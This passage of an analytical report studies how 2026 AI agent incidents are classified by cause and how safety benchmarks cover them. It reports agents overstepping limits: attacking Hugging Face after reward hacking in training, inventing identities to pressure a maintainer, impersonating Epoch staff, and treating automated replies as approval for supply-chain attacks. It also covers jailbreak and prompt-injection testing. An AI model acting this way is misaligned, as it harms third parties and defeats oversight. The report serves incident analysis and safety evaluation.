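The agents were meant to work separately and without internet access. But they all installed software through the same internal service, and on 8 July one of them began using it to leave notes that others could read. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood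 Research, another independent research group. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that keep trying for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goal. There are 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, and ExploitGym's developers had warned that some tasks might be impossible. Those 198 make up 22 per cent of all tasks but 93 per cent of those agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

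Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy it and received the reward. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that the model had probed out-of-bounds infrastructure more and more often as the run went on.

OpenAI and the outside investigators differ somewhat on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had discovered how to generate the "flag", the piece of data that proves success. They held back from using it because they assumed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As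 far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

The attack was therefore partly what Shah and colleagues call a mistake, since the agents did not know a fact about their surroundings. But their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. Their false belief helps explain why they targeted Hugging Face, and misalignment explains why they were willing to attack it.

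OpenAI staff also missed several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the ExploitGym runs, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop them. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the software service. OpenAI took that installation offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents set up the message board they used for the attack. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how important the agents' communication was.

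Any one of several changes might have prevented the breach. If every task had been solvable, the agents would have had much less reason to cheat, which suggests an error by the people who set the test. If training had not rewarded cheating, the agents might have given up on the impossible tasks, which suggests misalignment. OpenAI could also have stopped the tests in June, but its failure to do so is closer to negligence and doesn't clearly fit any of DeepMind's four areas.

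In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the software and standing instructions from its coding product Codex could cut the models' tendency to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure by more than 99 per cent. OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Checking these findings was outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' investigation.

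Asking which single change would have prevented the harm therefore doesn't identify a single category. But the changes differ in what they would prevent next time, and fixing ExploitGym's tasks would prevent only incidents that start in ExploitGym. The May episodes began with training tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible, and the company says it is hard to rule out such faults at the scale of its training. A model that responds to an impossible task by trying to break out will have other opportunities to do so, so misalignment seems the most useful label for anyone deciding what to do about the model.

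### The AI Security Institute's test runs

AISI tests models partly to find out whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. Its *Incident Report* explains that this is why AISI gives the models open internet access and disables some of their safety filters. On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI then found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

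In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The attempt included fake online identities meant to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). According to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by Willison, the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, caused no real-world harm.

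Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 per cent. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 4.5 and 14 per cent. All of them used one of two cybersecurity challenges, so that range applies only to very similar tests. The count of 17 actions to two does not show that Mythos 5 is more prone to this behaviour, because it does not account for how many runs each model had or for several actions occurring in one run.

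AISI identified five possible contributing factors. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, they include the disabled safeguards, the deliberate internet access and that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. The last factor could justify classifying the case as a mistake, because the agents lacked information about the limits of the test. That is plausible for an agent that scans the wrong website but much less convincing for one that invents people to pressure a stranger, although an explicit ban might have stopped that too.

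Removing internet access would have prevented all 19 actions in AISI's case and the break-ins during Irregular's tests. But that change suggests a different cause in each case, a setup error in Irregular's and a deliberate tradeoff in AISI's.

AISI and OpenAI had both removed protections to find out what a malicious user could achieve. No malicious user took part, and nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face or deceive a software maintainer. Protections against malicious users can also restrain a model that acts on its own. OpenAI reports that its usual safeguards would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym outputs as unsafe. If the protections are classed purely as a defence against misuse, turning them off seems reasonable when every user is a trusted researcher, and the danger is underestimated.

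### An impossible task and a real website

*Gemini*, an article by TecnoAndroid, describes a test in which Trajectory Labs deliberately gave its agents an impossible task. Trajectory Labs wanted to know whether the agents would do something unauthorised when they could not succeed, even with the protections built into the model's programming interface switched on. It told them to find the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and repeatedly ordered them never to stop or give up. It identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not independently confirmed this.

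On 20 October about 40 agents began searching Epoch's website for administrators' login details and private evaluation logs. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports 80 agents, possibly because it covers more of the experiment. Epoch noticed the activity and set up a decoy and a hotline for agents to message its staff. In three hours the decoy received 36,411 requests and the hotline received 487 messages, some from agents pretending to be Epoch employees.

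Trajectory Labs discovered this when it reread the transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the website. On 23 October some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real site. From 26 October Epoch agreed to further experiments, knowing that the agents would have internet access. The agents again reached Epoch's live infrastructure, and made more than 65,000 requests to the decoy. On 2 November Trajectory Labs suspended all its misalignment tests. Neither organisation has confirmed any exposure of Epoch's private data.

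Epoch's consent changes how to classify the later requests. An agent that pretended to be an employee on 20 October was deceiving an organisation that had not agreed to take part, while one that did so after 26 October was producing data for an experiment Epoch had joined. The model might be equally misaligned in both cases, but only the first is clearly an incident, and an examiner could not tell them apart by studying the model alone.

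Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs never asked the agents to break in or impersonate anyone, and that it admits it should have obtained Epoch's permission first. The agents had also been ordered never to give up, which is relevant to how the incident is classified. Trajectory Labs meant no harm, so this was not misuse in Shah and colleagues' sense. But it deliberately tried to provoke misconduct, gave the agents a route to somebody else's website and relied too heavily on the model's built-in protections. The incident is also hard to call an accident in the ordinary sense, because the agents did roughly what the experiment was designed to detect, although Trajectory Labs did not intend them to do it to Epoch.

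The table lists the causes of each incident by category. Some are still allegations or interpretations.

| Category | Hugging Face | AISI | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | No malicious user, but misuse safeguards off | No malicious user, but some misuse safeguards off | No malicious user, and built-in protections on |
| Misalignment | Agents knowingly left their task after training had rewarded cheating | An agent used fake identities to pressure a stranger | Agents impersonated staff and returned to the live site |
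| Mistake | Accidentally impossible tasks; a false belief about the scorer | No explicit limits on what agents could do online | Little sign of one, because the impossible task was deliberate |
| Structural | OpenAI says every major developer has the problem | No clear evidence | No shared standards for running such tests safely |
| Negligence, which has no clear category | Staff did not act on earlier warnings | Arguably, open internet access without explicit limits | No consent and too little monitoring |

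The first two incidents are hybrid because each needed causes from different categories, assuming the agents would have stayed within bounds if the testers had set up the tests differently. The Epoch case is hybrid only if negligence counts as a category, or if the lack of common standards contributed.

### Why the parties choose different labels

OpenAI was both the developer and the tester in the Hugging Face case, and its description of the incident changed as it investigated. On 21 July, it announced a "security incident during model evaluation". By 26 August, its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. The technical report gives lessons for both security and alignment.

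Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, described the agent as exploring what it could do, somewhat cautiously, and stressed that it was not trying to break things (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face can therefore reasonably call this an accident, in the sense that a system pursuing a test score caused harm without hostile intent. The company still had to respond as it would to any other attacker, because stolen credentials are equally dangerous regardless of the thief's intent.

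Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack, alleging that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the attack the "predictable result" of a culture of putting growth and rapid development before safety. The complaint describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified.

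Other testers point to their own procedures. Trajectory Labs admits to faults in how it ran its experiment, and AISI lists the conditions it set among the possible causes. One of Irregular's tests let Gemini into three organisations' websites. The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* quotes a Google vice president on the importance of training models to act responsibly, while Irregular spoke of an issue on its side that it had since fixed.

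These labels partly explain different things. Misalignment explains why the agents attacked, and weak security explains why they could. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security research firm IANS emphasises that OpenAI missed the warning signs. Bonta cites culture to explain why the company ran its tests that way. All four explanations could be correct.

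Developers and attorneys general also have an interest in the labels they use, so neither is a neutral classifier, though this doesn't make either label wrong. A developer can retrain a model, and calling the failure misalignment makes it a research problem that the whole industry shares. An attorney general can sue a company but not a model, so he needs a cause that lies in the company's conduct.

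Although Bonta's explanation concerns incentives, it is not structural under the 2019 test, because he claims that one company could have prevented the attack by behaving differently. OpenAI's reply is closer to a structural explanation, because if every major developer has the same problem, replacing OpenAI with a competitor might not have reduced the risk much. OpenAI presents this as a defence, which fits Rohin Shah's warning that the word "structural" can make it sound as though nobody is at fault.

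The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI should have seen the attack coming. OpenAI calls it an outlier caused by a rare and unexpected combination of events. The exact sequence would have been very difficult to predict, but by 5 July responders knew that agents had taken control of a service they were only supposed to download software from. The company resumed its tests two days later, though an attack of this general kind was foreseeable by then. That supports a charge of negligence better than it supports Bonta's explanation of OpenAI's motive, since a company can misjudge a warning without putting growth first. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on the claims.

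Sorting incidents by what the system did can avoid part of this dispute. Bonta and OpenAI could agree that an agent had acquired stolen credentials while still disagreeing about whose fault it was. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), takes this approach. It compares the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents with a list of warning signs for loss of control, such as deception and acquiring resources without permission.

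### How databases code the cause

Databases of AI risks and incidents have to use the same questions for every entry. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues published in 2024, collects risks from earlier lists and frameworks and codes the cause of each one in three fields:

- **Entity** is whether a human or an AI system causes the risk through a decision or action.
- **Intent** is whether the harm is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal, which the repository calls intentional or unintentional.
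- **Timing** is whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

Each field also has a third value, "other", for risks that fit neither of the first two values or whose source does not make clear which applies. The first edition covered 777 risks from 43 documents. About 15 per cent of the risks were "other" for entity, 27 per cent for intent and 24 per cent for timing. The repository has since more than doubled, so these shares may have changed.

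These figures do not show how many risks are hybrid, because the coders recorded how each source presented a risk. They could code a simple accident as "other" if its source never mentioned intent, and they could code a hybrid risk as one of the two main values if its source described only one of the causes.

Two careful coders could classify the Hugging Face breach differently. One might code the entity as "AI", because the agents carried out the attack, and the intent as "intentional", because getting into Hugging Face was an expected outcome of pursuing their goal. The other might choose "human", because OpenAI set up the test and left it running, and "unintentional", because nobody at OpenAI expected the attack. Both would be applying the definitions correctly, but they would disagree on two of the three fields because they chose to code different actors' actions.

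Timing is also hard to classify. OpenAI's research model was never going to be deployed, so its actions came before deployment, if that term applies at all. Trajectory Labs reached the Gemini model through Google's API, so the Epoch case looks like a failure after deployment, even though it was also a test.

The AI Incident Database collects reports of actual harms and near misses, largely from the news. It holds several classification schemes, including one from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. An early version of that scheme coded intent as "accident", "deliberate or expected", or "unclear". The second value groups deliberate harms with expected ones, which Krueger and the lawyers want to keep apart. The breach was expected on Bonta's account, in the sense that OpenAI should have foreseen it even though nobody wanted it, but it was an accident on OpenAI's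 account.

The question in a later version is whether someone intentionally designed the AI system to do harm. This is easier to answer, but it gives less information about hybrid failures. For an email assistant that was not designed to do harm, the answer is "no" both when it misreads an invoice by itself and when a criminal's planted text makes it send out the user's files, even though only the second case involves someone who intended harm.

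The MIT team has also built an incident tracker, in which a language model applies the repository's scheme to entries in the AI Incident Database. This makes it easy to classify thousands of reports, even several times each. But the model's answers may be consistent only because it misreads a report the same way each time.

No agreement rate for hybrid failures appears to have been published for any of these schemes. Slattery and colleagues list their reliance on a single reviewer for extracting and coding risks among the limitations of their work, so their first edition could not supply one. A high overall rate would not settle the question either. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

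*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose 10 incidents in 100 are hybrid, and two coders agree on 95 per cent of the others but only 40 per cent of the hybrids. Suppose also that they would agree half the time by chance in both groups. Their overall agreement is 89.5 per cent and kappa is 0.79, which most researchers would consider good. For the hybrids alone, kappa is −0.2, which is worse than chance. Database maintainers could detect this problem only by first identifying the hybrids and reporting agreement on them separately, and coders may well disagree about which incidents are hybrid.

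### How often such failures happen

Case reports can explain how a failure happened, but they are of little use for estimating how often such failures occur, which requires knowing how many agents could have failed in the same way. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that began on 8 July. About 700 of them joined the attack, but their failures were not independent, because the agents found one another's messages and shared their methods. The event can be counted as one incident or as several hundred, depending on whether the unit is the attack or the agent.

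Different sources also count different things. AISI counted 19 actions in 10 runs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has listed 44 incidents. In some, a large developer's agent went against what its user wanted, and in others it escaped from a test or fabricated its results. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the state attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These may range from a blocked connection to a serious break-in, so adding the figures would be meaningless.

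The public record is probably incomplete. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports California's claim that the figure of 80 is higher than both the number OpenAI had disclosed publicly and the number outside researchers had found. In September, volunteers kept discovering websites where AI agents had gathered. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) says their search began after Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test.

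Two independent lists of incidents could give a rough estimate of how many are missing, using a method ecologists use to count fish. If one list has 80 incidents, the other has 40, and 20 appear on both, then the second list contains a quarter of the incidents on the first. If it also contains a quarter of all incidents, there are about 160 in total. The estimate tends to be too low when the most conspicuous cases appear on both lists, as they probably would here. Nobody outside OpenAI and the attorney general's office can apply the method to OpenAI's 80 cases until one of them publishes the list.

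Public incidents are also unlikely to be typical. These three left transcripts because they happened during tests. When an agent causes harm in ordinary use, its owner may keep fewer records or never notice. A human attacker has reason to hide his part, so an incident that combines misuse and misalignment could easily enter a database as a plain malfunction. Misalignment may be prominent in the 2026 cases partly because of where people looked for incidents.

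Even the best-documented case has gaps. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, and it could redact non-public information from their report. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call often unreliable. They acknowledge that worries about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

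METR now wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. That access would help classify incidents as well as count them, because investigators could measure how much each cause contributed, which nobody can do from a written account. For example, they could rerun the Hugging Face tests with only solvable tasks, or with a model trained without rewards for cheating.

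## What do tests organised by source of harm cover, and what do they leave out?

Before releasing a model, developers mostly test for one source of harm at a time. They try to get the model to help a malicious user, plant hostile text in material it will read, and watch how it behaves when nobody is attacking it. A model can do well on all of these tests without ever being tested on two causes together.

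### How developers divide the work

OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on model safety that covers Astra's responses to harmful requests. The next chapter, on robustness, has separate parts on jailbreaks and prompt injection. Another section, on alignment, covers Astra's own conduct. OpenAI assesses dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding which abilities require extra safeguards.

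The misuse tests range from difficult conversations based on real ones to attacks by other AI models. In the hardest kind, an attacking model reads Astra's answers and changes its approach over several turns. OpenAI scores this by the worst case. If the attacker gets ten attempts, Astra fails if it gives unsafe help in any of them.

For prompt injection, OpenAI instead reports an average per attempt. Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks planted in other people's content. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would still have about a 19 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The same part of the card covers "direct" injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. The card therefore groups attacks partly by technique, putting malicious users in the same category as innocent users who receive a malicious email.

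The alignment section includes propensity evaluations. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Capability evaluations are harder to assign to one source. *Path to Astra* explains why OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach it. Astra had, for example, built a complete attack on a web browser that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI concluded that this level of ability required safeguards against both misuse, where malicious people use the model, and misalignment, where the model acts without authorisation. Anthropic's audit also spans both sources, because it counts cooperation with malicious users as misaligned behaviour.

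Structural risk gets much less attention. None of the seven points in the Astra card's overview concerns competition between developers or dependence on shared suppliers. DeepMind's safety plan names structural risk as one of its four areas but concentrates on misuse and misalignment. This is reasonable because a system card describes one model. By the 2019 definition, a structural risk stays about the same no matter which single developer changes its behaviour, so no score for Astra could measure it.

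But a developer knows some of the structural facts about its own release, such as which outside testers it shares with its rivals and how long its staff had to check the test environments. The Irregular incidents showed that both can matter, and a developer could report them without turning them into a score.

### One source per task

Academic researchers have used the same division. Kuntz and colleagues released OS-Harm in 2025 to test computer-use agents, which operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. OS-Harm has 150 tasks in three groups. In the first, the user deliberately asks for something harmful. In the second, the user is innocent but the agent encounters planted instructions. The third tests whether the agent does something unsafe even when nobody is hostile.

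Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, ran OS-Harm on two models released after it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet behaved harmfully in 9.0 per cent of the tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus in 9.3 per cent. Anthropic has since replaced both models, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents.

The overall failure rate also doesn't show which group of tasks the failures came from, which is what a developer most needs to know. If the three groups are the same size, 9 per cent could mean that a model failed 27 per cent of the tasks in one group and none in the other two. Two models with the same overall failure rate might then need completely different fixes.

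Results for each group would still leave out combinations, because each OS-Harm task varies only one source of harm. For example, an agent working for a malicious user doesn't also encounter text planted by a third party, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent that copes with each problem separately would cope with both at once.

### Innocent users and ordinary instructions

Ding and colleagues argue that existing tests mostly cover hostile instructions, whether from the user or from planted text. In their benchmark, OS-BLIND, the user's instruction is always innocent. Two experts designed its 300 tasks by hand.

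In 159 of the tasks, the danger is already in the agent's surroundings, such as a fake login page or a scam email. In the other 141, the agent causes the harm by doing the job, for example by forwarding a document to someone outside the company without noticing that it contains confidential passwords. Ding and colleagues count only harmful outcomes, so an agent that visits a fake login page but enters no personal details counts as safe. GPT-4o judged most of the tasks against written descriptions of what would count as harm. Ding and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human experts on two systems and found close agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.95 and 0.86).

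| System | Danger in the surroundings | Harm from doing the job | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open-source models | 96–100% | 90–99% | 94–99% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 82% | 62% | 73% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 55% | 40% | 48% |
| GPT-5 as planner, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet carrying out the steps | 93% | 92% | 93% |

These rates are higher than a user would see in a single attempt, because a task counts as a failure if any of three runs ends in harm. For Opus, 144 tasks ended in harm at least once. Of these, 89 did so in all three runs and 55 in one or two, so the average rate for a single run must be between 36 and 42 per cent, which is still far above Opus's 9 per cent on OS-Harm.

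"Innocent" describes only the user. In 50 of the tasks, the testers inject a misleading pop-up written to fit what the agent is doing, which is close to prompt injection. Leaving those tasks out changes the totals only slightly, to 69 per cent for Sonnet and 49 per cent for Opus. Criminals are also behind every real phishing page, though they usually target people rather than agents. Many of these tasks therefore resemble the office worker's email.

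Some of the harms are also debatable. On one site, Opus recognised that it was looking at sports betting and still wrote a strategy guide, as its instructions required. This counts as a failure, but a user might have wanted the guide.

In one of the benchmark's most informative comparisons, Ding and colleagues rewrote the tasks so that the user openly asked for harm, and kept the other conditions the same. Failure rates fell substantially. When the Claude models refused, they almost always did so at the first step, and they rarely reconsidered once they had begun. A model that refuses openly harmful requests may therefore still do the same damage when the request sounds ordinary.

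The software around a model also made a large difference. In a multi-agent system, one model plans the work and gives another a series of small steps. Ding and colleagues selected 43 tasks that Sonnet consistently refused when working alone but that the system never refused when GPT-5 was the planner. In a fresh test, Sonnet caused harm in 28 per cent of these tasks when given the original instructions and in 79 per cent when given the planner's list of steps. A small step such as "type the username" does not look suspicious in the way that "log in to this bank and transfer the money" can. A company that tested Sonnet alone would have learned little about its safety in this system.

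Defences helped unevenly. Ding and colleagues chose 50 tasks that Opus had failed in every run and added an instruction to look for harm and refuse it. Opus's failure rate fell from 100 to 50 per cent, but Sonnet's fell only from 98 to 84 per cent. MirrorGuard, a separate program that watches an agent and intervenes, cut one open-source model's failure rate from 100 to 24 per cent, but it also refused 17 of 36 tasks in an ordinary test of usefulness.

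Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, go further and exclude all attackers. They look for unsafe behaviour that departs from what the user wanted when both the instruction and the surroundings are harmless. In their main example, a user asks for a new account with limited access to a computer. The agent sets it up but also turns on password logins for the whole machine, which makes every account easier to attack.

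Such failures are rare in ordinary use, so Jones and colleagues wrote a program, AutoElicit, to search for them. A language model first takes an ordinary task and proposes a harm that could plausibly occur, along with a small change to the instruction that would make that harm more likely. The program then has an agent carry out the altered instruction, examines what the agent did and adjusts the wording again. It must keep the instruction realistic and harmless throughout.

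The search began with 361 altered instructions. It got Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, to do harm with up to 72.5 per cent of those about the operating system and up to 60.8 per cent of those involving several applications. People then checked 117 of the successful instructions, which also caused harm when given to a range of other companies' agents.

These percentages measure how well the search works. They can't be used to estimate how often such harm occurs, because an ordinary user doesn't keep rewording a request until it triggers a harmful response. But a developer with millions of users should expect some of them to use a wording that triggers one by chance, and the search shows that such wordings aren't hard to find.

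It is also unclear which category these failures belong to. Jones and colleagues count only cases in which the agent deliberately works towards the harmful result, and exclude mistakes such as clicking "Delete" when it meant to click "Save". Yet they attribute the harm to misread instructions, and an agent that doesn't know what its user wants is close to what DeepMind calls a mistake. They distinguish deliberate actions from mistakes by reading the agent's written reasoning, which they acknowledge is an imperfect guide. Anthropic had to revise its first account of the Irregular incidents because it had trusted such reasoning too much.

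*Just Do It!?* describes a third benchmark, BLIND-ACT, whose 90 tasks test whether agents pursue a goal regardless of whether it is safe, sensible or possible. One of its three types of task involves contradictory or impossible goals. This type is especially relevant because impossible tasks contributed to both the Hugging Face breach and the probing of Epoch's website.

Developers have also started to test in this area. OpenAI reports that in realistic browsing and office settings, Astra is much less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions or destroy data. The company also tested conversations in which the danger comes from the context rather than from an explicitly harmful request.

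### Do the benchmarks agree about which models are safe?

Leaving out a source of harm would matter less if safety were a single quality, because a model that did well on one kind of test would then tend to do well on the others. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) sorted 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 into ten categories of risk and counted how many had each category as a main subject.

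| Risk category | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct misuse | An agent carries out a fraud at its user's request | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | An agent obeys text in a stranger's email | 5 |
| Tool misuse and unsafe actions | An agent sends money to the wrong account | 5 |
| Goal misalignment | An agent breaks a safety rule to meet a target | 4 |
| Multi-agent risks | Several agents collude to fix prices | 9 |
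| Memory and state | False notes in an agent's memory affect later sessions | 7 |
| Environment and ecosystem | A household robot creates a physical hazard | 3 |
| Autonomy and control | An agent resists being shut down | 6 |
| Privacy and data | An agent reveals confidential records | 6 |
| Robustness and reliability | An agent acts on a fact it invented | 0 |

The counts add up to more than 40 because some benchmarks have two main subjects. Seven benchmarks touch on robustness, but none has it as a main subject. This gap is odd because an error can grow over a long series of steps without an attacker or a bad motive.

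Li and colleagues also classified the benchmarks by the source of the pressure on the agent. The pressure comes from hostile content in the agent's surroundings in 13 benchmarks, from other agents in nine, from the structure of the task in eight, from the agent's own tendencies in six and from the user in four. "Structural" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of the field, describing an incentive inside the task, such as a sales target that the agent can meet only by breaking a rule. None of the ten risk categories covers the pressure on a developer to skip a check.

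The nine multi-agent benchmarks come closest to testing structural risk in the original sense. One of them, ColludeBench, simulates markets in which agents can secretly cooperate. When the agents cooperated secretly, the benefit to consumers fell from 79.3 to zero on the benchmark's scale. But all nine benchmarks use isolated simulations and give agents only a limited set of tools, and none tests how one agent's failure spreads through others.

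Li and colleagues assigned each of the 40 benchmarks to one of five sources of pressure, choosing the closest where a benchmark fell between two, so their catalogue doesn't show how many benchmarks combine sources. A single author made the initial ratings of risk coverage. Three language models flagged almost none of these for correction, but Li and colleagues say that this is no substitute for independent human raters.

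To find out whether benchmarks agree, they ran 12 models on four of them. AgentHarm tests harmful requests from users, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench puts agents under pressure to meet performance targets. They compared the four rankings using Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if every benchmark puts the models in the same order. For *m* benchmarks and *n* models,

*W* = 12*S*/(*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

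A model's rank total is the sum of its ranks across the benchmarks, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total. *S* is large when the benchmarks agree, because some models then have very low totals and others very high ones, and smaller when they disagree, because the totals are similar.

*W* was 0.10, with a *p*-value of 0.94, so Li and colleagues found no evidence of agreement. Four random rankings would give a *W* of 0.25 on average. At 0.10, the average correlation between pairs of rankings was (4 × 0.10 − 1)/3, or −0.2. If anything, a model that ranked well on one benchmark tended to rank slightly worse on another.

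Twelve models and four benchmarks make a small sample, but an average correlation of only about 0.26 would have been statistically significant, so a strong common factor of "safety" would probably have shown up. The sources of harm may not explain all of the disagreement between the benchmarks, which also differ in tools, scoring and realism. Models with nearly equal scores can also easily swap ranks. Still, this evidence gives no reason to expect an agent that refuses to help criminals to resist a planted email too.

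### Ability and tendency in one test

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a fairly pure test of ability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network, Zero Energy, that AISI built without deliberate weaknesses. The models, with their safeguards switched off, had to take control of the network's research systems. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

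This test shows what the models can do when told to attack. It doesn't show whether they would attack unasked, and AISI did not measure how much they would help a human criminal. Even this narrow test included an accidental cause. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, which made the start easier than AISI intended.

In its September test of GPT-6 Astra, AISI instead gave the agents a security task and watched whether they would also attack software outside it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack hides malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra invented identities to deceive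 developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. The test was simulated, so no real person was affected.

A model completes an unrequested attack only if it tries and is good enough to succeed. The reported rate is the product of the two:

P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success if attempted)

Suppose Sol tried in half of its runs and succeeded in one attempt out of eight, for a success rate of 6.3 per cent of all runs. If Astra tried in only a third of its runs but succeeded in seven attempts out of eight, its rate would be 29.2 per cent. Astra would be more dangerous than Sol even though it tried less often. A propensity evaluation that counted attempts would show an improvement, and a capability evaluation would show greater skill but not that the model used it unasked.

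This could partly explain why OpenAI and AISI reached different conclusions. OpenAI found Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, while AISI found that it attacked out-of-scope targets more often than earlier OpenAI models. Ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Astra also took the separate steps, such as creating fake identities, more often. The tests also differed in that OpenAI's simulation used its own staff's coding tasks, while AISI put the agents in a situation much like its July incident. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

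The test environment also contributed to the result. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A company that leaves agents to work overnight might well set up a similar reply, so part of the 29.2 per cent may come from an ordinary deployment choice. AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

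The main limit on the result is that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it. AISI had also switched off the filters OpenAI designed to block such attacks. Because AISI used what it knew from earlier incidents, the test could find a failure similar to one that had already happened. AISI says detecting new kinds of failure in advance is still unsolved.

### What each test takes for granted

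A tester studying one source of harm has to assume the others will cause no trouble. Each assumption below is reasonable for its test, but each has proved false in a case from 2026 or in an experiment.

| Test | What the tester varies | What the tester takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation for misuse | The difficulty of the task | The model tries its best and stays within the test |
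| Jailbreak red teaming | The attacker's requests | The filters around the model will fail for different reasons |
| Prompt injection test | The planted text | The agent has sensible permissions and no harmful aim of its own |
| Propensity evaluation | The situation the model is in | The user means well, and the model does not change its behaviour for the test |

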